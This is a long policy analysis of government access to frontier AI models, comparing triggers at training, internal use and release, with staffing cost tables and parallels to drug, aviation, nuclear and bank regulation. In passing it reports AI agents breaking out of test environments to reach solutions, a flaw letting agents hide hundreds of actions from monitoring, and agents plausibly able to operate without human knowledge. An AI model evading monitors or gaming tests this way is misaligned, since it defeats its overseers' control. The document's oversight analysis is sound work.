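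Different companies' scores are also hard to compare, since each uses its own test text and divides it into tokens differently. Microsoft made a direct comparison by using OpenAI's test set and token divisions, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. A government testing body could keep a common test text secret and run it on every developer's checkpoints, which would require only the probabilities the model gives to each next token. Outsiders cannot currently verify OpenAI's numbers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal does not specify what milestone would allow developers to go further, how anyone would measure it or who would check.

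### Safety cases before reinforcement learning

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI had not yet resumed training its most capable models after the incident of 20 September. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the company.

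A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to industries where failures can kill, and describes it in terms of deploying a system in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended it to development, which includes training and fine-tuning. OpenAI calls safety cases a "north star" but says it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of ability.

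Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating and clean up the training tasks. They should try to break out of their own test environments, using checkpoints from the run as attackers. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that a live monitor should alert someone on call and be able to pause the run automatically, and that the company should store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal use or release.

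The reviewers would be the company's own executives. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto a run. The safety case would also count in the performance reviews of those responsible for the run. Several vetoes make it harder for an enthusiastic team to push a run through, but everyone who holds one works for a company with an interest in building the model.

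A government could use the safety case as the trigger for access. If the law required the company to send it to officials before continuing a run, engineers would have to wait until it was sent, so the date would be hard to misstate. Officials could ask for the checkpoint from which the run would continue, the results of smaller trial runs and the records of attempts to break out. They would be examining the model at the stage when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in 2026.

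There is some evidence that outside inspectors would find weaknesses. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research discovered several new ones, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified this. Neither group needed a finished model, because they were examining the company's defences. Inspecting those defences during training may well be more useful than testing the half-trained model's knowledge.

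In January 2025, METR called for forecasts before training, an earlier stage than OpenAI's guidelines covered. METR also wanted companies to avoid developing models that their safeguards cannot handle, and to disclose how they decide to scale up. It compared AI developers to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and to makers of nuclear technology, which governments require to take strong security measures long before anyone uses their products. But it asked for scrutiny by independent experts, not for government officials to have access during training.

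### The case against a state presence

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proposed international standards on AI safety are not meant as a system of licensing, mandatory testing before release or model approval, and that each country would decide whether to write them into law. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass successive capability thresholds. It does not specify how anyone would enforce this or what role governments would play.

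Most of a company's secrets are also in its training process, so officials who examine a run closely may see the data mixture and methods that rivals would most like to have. Pachocki hesitated to publish even the perplexity scores because they show competitors where OpenAI stands. Companies fear that an agency could leak such details, lose them to hackers or have to disclose them under transparency laws. Kwon and Casper consider these fears legitimate but note that companies in other sectors share secrets with regulators without making them public. For example, drug companies give the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols before testing starts and results while it continues.

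American officials and executives have argued repeatedly that any slowdown could give China a decisive lead. This is a serious argument against a hold during training, when hundreds of thousands of chips might stand idle. It is weaker against access without a hold, and weaker still against a quarterly form. Companies also delay their own work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. OpenAI complains that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A duty that applied to every American developer would remove some of that disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not against foreign ones.

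The most persuasive objection to early access is that it may create false confidence in a model's safety. A company could cite a clean government test from the middle of pre-training long after reinforcement learning had changed the model, and officials might find it awkward to object later even though they had approved nothing. Notice does not create this problem, because a filing about chips and dates is not evidence that the model is safe.

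## What would earlier access cost, and how intrusive would it be?

A few officials can read a quarterly form about chips and dates, but access requires engineers who can test a model, and the American government employs very few of them. Congress has given CAISI $10 million a year for three years running, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), which has modelled the centre's costs, estimates that CAISI has about $15 million for 2026 because it also has a $10 million federal loan to spend over two years.

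Comparisons of CAISI with Britain's AISI differ, probably because of the loan. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer, which counts the loan, reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. AISI has roughly 100 employees, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), so by Transformer's ratio CAISI probably has about 30.

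CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. Associated Press reports that it hired a director in April 2026 who lost the job within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials, about a tenth of the staff, to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information.

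Both governments struggle to match company pay. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000, and The New York Times found that many of them had given up multimillion-dollar packages. IFP assumes that each technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the centre's $10 million would cover at most 28 technical employees, with nothing left for computing or contractors.

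CAISI may get more money. A House bill would give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. The administration has asked for $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that $26 million would fund a limited centre and $84 million would fund one that could do everything the government has asked of it. In October Britain announced an additional £120 million for AISI, which now gets £66 million a year, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

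### What one evaluation takes

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, 21 months after its first agreements with developers, or about 23 a year. AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years, or about 15 a year. These rates aren't directly comparable, since several evaluations may concern one model. Dividing AISI's 100 or so technical staff by 15 models gives nearly seven staff-years per model. That greatly overstates the time spent on testing, because the same people also build the tests and do research, and the institute was smaller when it started.

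Computing costs less than staff. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face's site, reports that one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. A single benchmark can cost far more than average on a frontier model, $2,829 in one case, and nine at that price would cost about $25,000 per model. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that thorough and timely testing of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year. Even so, IFP budgets computing at only 8% of staff and overhead costs, and Khan expects scarce experts and classified computing facilities to limit CAISI more than raw computing power.

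How long a test takes depends on what the testers want to know. AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. One successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but testers need much longer to estimate the most a model can do. Examining how companies use models internally takes longer still. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a four-week assessment of internal models at four companies and came out about two months after the assessment ended.

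### The workload under each trigger

Suppose five developers each release three models a year. A release trigger would lead to 15 access events a year. An internal-use trigger would lead to at least as many, and to 20 if each developer also had one model a year that it never released. A training trigger would lead to 60 to 105 if a compute-based rule set four to seven checkpoints for each of the 15 released models.

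The table below assumes that a thorough evaluation takes ten people 20 business days and that a light check takes two people five days. The 20 days come from the EU's code of practice, but the team sizes are guesses. Each tester is assumed to work 220 days a year and cost $350,000 a year, which is IFP's figure. Changing the team sizes would change the totals, but not the ratios between the triggers if every event gets the same treatment.

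| Measure | Release | Internal use | Training checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access events a year | 15 | 15 to 20, or more | 60 to 105 |
| Testers needed if every event gets a thorough evaluation | 14 | 14 to 18 | 55 to 95 |
| Cost of those testers | $4.8 million | $4.8 to $6.4 million | $19 to $33 million |
| Testers needed if each model gets one thorough evaluation and only light checks otherwise | 14 | 14 to 18 | 16 to 18 |
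| Computing for nine benchmarks per event | $0.4 million | $0.4 to $0.5 million | $1.5 to $2.7 million |
| Delay per model if the company must stop for 20 business days at each event | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 16 to 28 weeks |
| What the company hands over | The finished product, with and without safeguards | A research tool without safeguards, its permissions and logs | Checkpoints, training records and possibly weights |

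Release tests alone would occupy about half the people that CAISI's appropriation can pay for, and the centre also has to write standards and study foreign models. Thorough evaluations at every training checkpoint would need two to three times its entire staff. At AISI's rate of seven staff-years per model, these evaluations would need 400 to 700 people.

Light checks remove most of this difference. If testers examine each model thoroughly once and check it lightly at the other points, seven checkpoints per model need only 30% more staff than one test at release. Staffing therefore depends much more on the number of thorough evaluations than on the number of checkpoints. Starting access at internal use could cost more than light-touch access during training if companies keep many models in-house, or if every large change to a model requires a thorough evaluation.

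But a light check can miss a lot. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* found that raising an agent's computing limit changes both how capable it appears and how fast frontier AI seems to be advancing. Light checks use low limits, so they are likely to understate what a model can do. The software around a model matters too. In an experiment described in the Hugging Face article, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the researchers set up the agent. A light check is better suited to showing whether a model has changed since its last thorough evaluation, but it can do this only if testers keep the same limits and software.

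### When the testers fall behind

Evaluation teams with enough capacity for the year can still fall short in the busiest weeks. Two ten-person teams could complete 22 thorough evaluations a year, more than the 15 needed at release, but they could not have handled September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI launched five models.

If the American AI Security Act had applied to all five models and each company had submitted its model 30 days before launch, the two teams would have started on Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in early August and finished the second evaluation on 31 August. The other three models would have arrived on 23 August, for launch on 22 September. Because both teams were busy, the first of these three evaluations would have finished on 25 September at the earliest, three days after the hold expired. To finish all five in time, the agency would have needed five teams, or 50 people,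 most of whom would have been free for other work during the rest of the year.

Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, warned about OpenAI's proposal that a testing requirement with a deadline constrains companies only to the extent that the testers can keep up. Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or giving it a limited extension instead of letting the company go ahead automatically. In the September example, a 30-day extension would have let the two teams finish two of the three late evaluations in time. Part of the burden of government understaffing would then fall on the companies, which would wait longer.

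The problem would be far worse with an early trigger. Two teams that had to evaluate 105 checkpoints thoroughly would miss about four in five deadlines. Each time, the company could go ahead and later point out that the government had a chance to object.

### What companies would have to give up

A release trigger requires the least disclosure from a company. Testers get a product that rivals can soon buy and examine, plus a version without its safeguards. The main secret they learn is the upcoming launch, which is sensitive only for weeks.

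Testers given access during internal use would see what the company is working on. Kwon and Casper note that in-house systems may handle sensitive data, including proprietary code, business strategy and detailed records of user behavior. An agent's logs could therefore expose private information about people who never agreed to share it with officials. The company could remove such material before handing over the logs, but that would take work, and testers would have to trust the edited logs.

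Access during training exposes a company's data mixture and methods, which government testers don't usually see today. AISI advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how top models are trained. Even companies that already cooperate with AISI would therefore have to share information they have so far kept private.

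Government testers can also take secrets with them when they change jobs. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and some AISI staff use the same phrase for their time in government. A tester who has read one company's training records could be working for a competitor a year later. Khan expects such moves to be nearly unavoidable, because few people outside the companies have the skills, and recommends conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods. But a long cooling-off period would make it even harder to recruit people for government jobs, which already pay less.

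Earlier access would also interrupt developers more often. Under a release trigger, each of the five developers would face three evaluations a year. Evaluating each of its three models at seven checkpoints would raise that to 21, or one every two and a half weeks. If each evaluation lasted four weeks, a developer would have between one and two under way at any time, on average, and it might be simpler to keep evaluators there permanently.

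Every evaluation adds a security risk. If the state takes a copy of the weights, the company has to rely on the state's security as well as its own. If testers work through an interface, the company has to defend another connection to its servers. At 105 events a year, the state could hold dozens of copies. Early checkpoints would be of little use to a thief, but late ones could be nearly as capable as the finished model. Unreleased models may also be especially attractive targets, because a spy could not buy access to them.

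### Ways to reduce the burden

Some of these burdens are lighter than they look because few companies would bear them, but Khan notes that the number of assessments could grow as companies produce more model versions and use more of them internally. A threshold of 10^25 operations could also cover more companies than one of 10^26, and each additional company would add to the total burden.

Most of the delay comes from pausing training, since a company can otherwise give testers a copy of a checkpoint and keep going. If it had to stop for 20 business days at each of seven checkpoints, a 100-day training run would be paused for 28 weeks. Four such stops would take 16 weeks, which is longer than the training itself.

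If training continues during testing, results from an early checkpoint go out of date. In the 100-day run that ends at 10^27 operations, suppose testers receive their first checkpoint on day 1 and report four weeks later. By then, the company has trained the model with 29 times as much compute. A checkpoint from day 64 is more useful, because the model will have had only about 1.4 times as much compute by the end of a four-week test. Lawmakers could get better evidence with fewer staff by requiring light checks early and the thorough evaluation late.

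Testers can also work on the developer's premises, so the weights stay where they are. METR has shown this is practical. Its tester worked from inside Anthropic during the three weeks of attacks on the company's monitoring, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. For its wider assessment, METR saw the raw written reasoning of the four companies' most capable internal models and non-public information about how staff used them. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small operation without human knowledge, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

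METR also reports that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies removed nothing from the published report that was important to its conclusions. This shows that a company can protect its secrets without making an assessment useless. But all four companies volunteered, and a company compelled to admit officials might be less helpful.

On-site work is more limiting for a government than for METR, because officials can't put classified questions about weapons on a company's ordinary servers. Either the company provides a cleared facility or the model goes to a government one. NIST confirmed in May that CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, so some copies of the model or connections to it may be unavoidable even if most of the work happens on site.

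Companies could also cover part of the cost of testing by supplying computing power. METR accepts access and free model use from developers, but no payment for its risk assessments. An agency could do the same, but it would need a right to as much use as its tests require, because a company that limits the agency's use affects how capable its model appears.

Automation offers the largest saving on repeated tests. IFP budgets $24.6 million a year for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running the evaluations. An early trigger would mainly increase the running costs, because testers could use the same automated tests at each checkpoint. IFP expects tests to last for many years without major updates. That seems optimistic, because models have already outgrown many of the tests that companies and METR use. A raw checkpoint would also need different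 tests from a finished assistant.

IFP points out that evaluators must still read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was flawed. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the booking would record a success even if the agent had made a serious mistake along the way. If testers had relied only on final answers in the cases of 2026, they could have given a high score to an agent that had broken out of its test environment to find the solution.

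## Could staged or standing access replace a single starting point?

Thorough evaluations account for most of the cost of government access, so lawmakers could give officials information that costs little to provide early on and save the expensive testing for later. Under staged access, officials would see more of a model as the company came to rely on it. The other alternative to a single starting point is standing access, under which evaluators work inside the company all the time and don't have to wait for a triggering event.

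### Three stages in the 24-week case

The company in the earlier example let 50 researchers use a new model in week 1, brought in thousands of agents from week 6 and released the model at the start of week 24. In this example, the training run took 20 weeks. A staged law could require the company to give notice 30 days before a large training run, give testers the model without safeguards 20 business days before letting the model change the main code or start training runs, and give officials the finished model for a full evaluation 30 days before release. Only the last stage would come with a hold.

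| When | What the company does | What officials know | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 24 weeks before week 1 | Files its notice | The site, the dates and the planned compute | Ask questions and reserve testers |
| Week 1 | Lets 50 researchers use the model | Nothing new | Ask whether training has ended |
| Week 2 | Submits the model | The permissions it plans to grant, and more about the model's abilities as tests proceed | Test the model without safeguards |
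| Week 6 | Gives 5,000 agents access to the main code | The test results | Warn the company, but not stop it |
| Weeks 7 to 18 | Expands to 30,000 agents and keeps changing the model | Whatever changes the company reports | Ask about them |
| Week 19 | Submits the release version | The finished model and its safeguards, as tests proceed | Test both and delay the release |
| Week 24 | Releases the model | The results of the full evaluation | Compare the product with the version they tested |

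Officials would get the model almost 18 weeks earlier than under a release rule with the same 30-day review. They would probably also learn of its skill at cyberattacks about four weeks before the company's own tests revealed it.

The notice is useful even though it contains few facts. A company could still disguise the second stage, but officials would know that a large training run was due to end around week 1 and could ask what had happened to the model. Missing one stage would also do less harm than missing the only trigger in a single-trigger system, because another stage would follow.

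The scheme works worst for a model that never reaches the later stages, such as OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face attack. Officials would have received at most a notice, and perhaps none if OpenAI had built the model by further training a base model it had already reported. Lawmakers could make risky tests trigger the second stage too, but testers would then have many more models to examine.

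Officials would depend on the company's reports for almost 14 weeks, between week 6 and week 19. Kwon and Casper argue that no single checkpoint can capture the combined risk of a system that can call on other AI systems, change the code they depend on and start training runs that alter later systems. Three checkpoints are better than one, but the agents in this case would have those powers throughout those weeks.

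Officials who found the cyber skill in week 5 could only warn the company. A hold at the second stage would fix that. Since the company submits the model four weeks ahead, the hold would delay it only if the testers were late or found something serious. But the scheme needs two thorough evaluations per model, so it would take about twice as many testers as a release rule.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar for American legislation on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, according to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026). The state could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before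 using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and the authorities could extend the wait.

If the wait began when training ended, at the start of week 1, it would last into week 9 or week 13. The company could not have let ten researchers use the model to work on its successor in week 1, or let agents start training runs in week 6. Either length would leave enough time for a 20-business-day evaluation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait of its own. That is ten business days, half of what such an evaluation needs.

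Amodei's proposal delays the use of AI that most worries advocates of early access, but someone still has to decide which models are much more capable than their predecessors. The risk assessments have a similar weakness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he does not know how to specify a report that would be hard for a company to game. He accuses Anthropic of already writing one framework to satisfy California's law and another for its own use.

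### How drug and aircraft regulators stage their access

American drug law begins government review well before sale. Under the Food and Drug Administration's rules for investigational drugs, a company must send the agency its laboratory and animal results and its trial plan, then wait 30 days before giving the drug to anyone. The agency can put the trial on hold during that time or later. Trials typically start with 20 to 80 people, then expand to several hundred and later to as many as several thousand, much as the AI company's model spread from 50 researchers to 30,000 agents.

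The agency gained much of this control after Congress strengthened drug law in 1962, in response to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. The agency had not approved thalidomide for sale, but the drug's American distributor had supplied it to more than a thousand doctors to try on patients. Sale was too late a starting point because people could be harmed earlier. METR makes the same argument about AI.

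But a company's first use of a model is hard to identify, unlike a person's first dose of a drug. A drug also stays the same from the first trial to the last, so early results remain relevant, whereas the model that testers examine in week 2 may differ greatly from the one they examine in week 19. A 30-day wait is short compared with drug trials that last for years, but it would have taken up more than two-thirds of the six weeks in which only Anthropic had Mythos Preview.

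Aircraft makers bring in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) earlier still, when they apply for a type certificate, the official approval of a design. The application date generally determines which airworthiness standards the design must meet. The FAA then reviews design data, inspects parts and takes part in test flights while development continues. Starting early suits aircraft because a wing is expensive to redesign once built, and an inspector who saw only the finished aircraft could not check how engineers had calculated the loads.

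The FAA can work this way because it has detailed published standards for structures, engines and controls. Nobody has comparable standards for an AI model, so officials who arrived at the design stage would have little to check the plans against. The FAA also approves a fixed design and must approve any major changes to it, whereas AI developers may change a model every week.

Even a regulator that is present throughout development can miss an important change. Late in the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing gave an automatic flight-control system more power. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA officials about that system. Those officials decided what training pilots would need. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Staged access to AI models would have the same weakness between stages,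 because the regulator would rely on the company to report changes.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who are always present could see some of those changes directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He wanted governments to require the same of other developers. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists the terms he offered, including desks, badges, company computers and direct contact with staff. Evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely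 unfavourable.

Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. At the end of September, six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

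The companies were less generous in negotiations. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

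Anthropic has come closer to its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that on 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architecture details when the stakes justify it. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

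Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic will also pay Accenture, a consulting firm, directly to evaluate its models. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

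OpenAI announced its own, more limited arrangements in November. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, looking at training, tests and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told the broadcaster that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

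The non-profit Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of how its models behave. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its access includes at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. OpenAI decides on requests for further access. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilots but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

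The 24-week case shows how a pilot differs from a permanent presence. Evaluators who started in week 1 and stayed for six weeks would leave when the first agents had been working on the main code for only a week. A team that stayed for four months would leave in about week 18, before the company submitted the release version. A permanent team would be there throughout, so the date internal use began would matter much less.

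Permanent teams still can't read everything. After the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Wijk's team was investigating about 1,200 agents. METR's six people at Anthropic face about 30,000 on the main platform alone, and will have to rely heavily on the company's monitors and on staff who tell them where to look.

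Staff may hesitate to help outside evaluators. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders.

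### What officials could do that METR can't

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and the company could end the arrangement. A law could let officials stay against the company's wishes, demand documents and fine the company for refusing. Knowingly giving a federal official materially false information is already a crime. Officials can also go to court. California sued OpenAI the week the company announced its assessors, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

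Private evaluators have some advantages over officials besides better pay. METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, subject to redactions, which CAISI can no longer do. But the government may learn little from private evaluators' reports. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not to any state body, and the public version will leave out the internal-only models that most concern advocates of early access.

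Lawmakers could require companies to admit evaluators and also require those evaluators to report to officials. Amodei wants the first requirement in law. The FRONTIER Act comes close to the second, since officials could obtain private verifiers' unredacted reports, but it does not require the verifiers to be on site permanently. Officials would also need some say in who the evaluators are, because companies currently choose their own, and OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce staff who take part.

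### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

Nuclear regulation is the closest model for a permanent government presence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. Plants must provide them with office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Plant staff may not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. Apollo's team at OpenAI, by contrast, has to tell the company before talking seriously to an employee who is not on the list.

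A company needs a licence before it can build or run a reactor, so inspectors know where to go and when. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorised resident inspectors in 1977 and expanded the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. That accident began with an equipment failure during ordinary operation, and operators' mistakes made it worse. Approving the design in advance could not have prevented those mistakes. The case for watching models in internal use is similar, since the misbehaviour of OpenAI's long-horizon model was also discovered only in use.

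But a reactor stays in one place, its design changes slowly, and its licence sets numerical limits that inspectors can check against instrument readings. An AI company can run copies of a model in several data centres, and there is no agreed measure of whether agents are about to break out of a test. Inspectors would have to spend much of their time reading logs and questioning staff, which takes more people. At METR's scale of six per company, five developers would need 30 inspectors, about as many people as CAISI probably employs.

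Amodei prefers to compare embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. Federal law generally requires regulators to examine every insured bank on site once a year, or every 18 months for smaller, sound ones. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has also long kept resident teams at the largest national banks. Banks must accept this supervision because they have a charter and deposit insurance, whether or not they launch a new product. Depositors can't judge a bank's risks from outside, and the insurance fund has to pay if the bank fails, so examiners need to find trouble before customers notice it.

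An AI law could give the government standing access to any developer that passes a threshold for training compute or spending. Lawmakers would still have to choose the threshold, but they would no longer have to define internal use, and inspectors could examine a model that never reached customers just as they could any other. If a company first passed the threshold by training its first very large model, it might finish that model before inspectors arrived, unless the duty to provide access began when the company gave notice of the training run.

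Bank examiners can draw on accounts, capital ratios and long experience of failures, while AI evaluators have much less to work with. Even so, after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had been too slow to make it fix those they found. OpenAI's staff reacted in much the same way to the agents' message board in 2026, so merely having inspectors alongside them might not have changed the outcome.

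Banks have also had to worry about whether examiners keep their data secure. The OCC disclosed a serious breach of its own email system in 2025. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in July 2026 American bank regulators said they would limit how they send and store highly sensitive information, use on-site reviews as an alternative, and tell banks within 72 hours if data had been compromised. Government officials could likewise read an AI company's training records on the company's own screens and take away only their notes.
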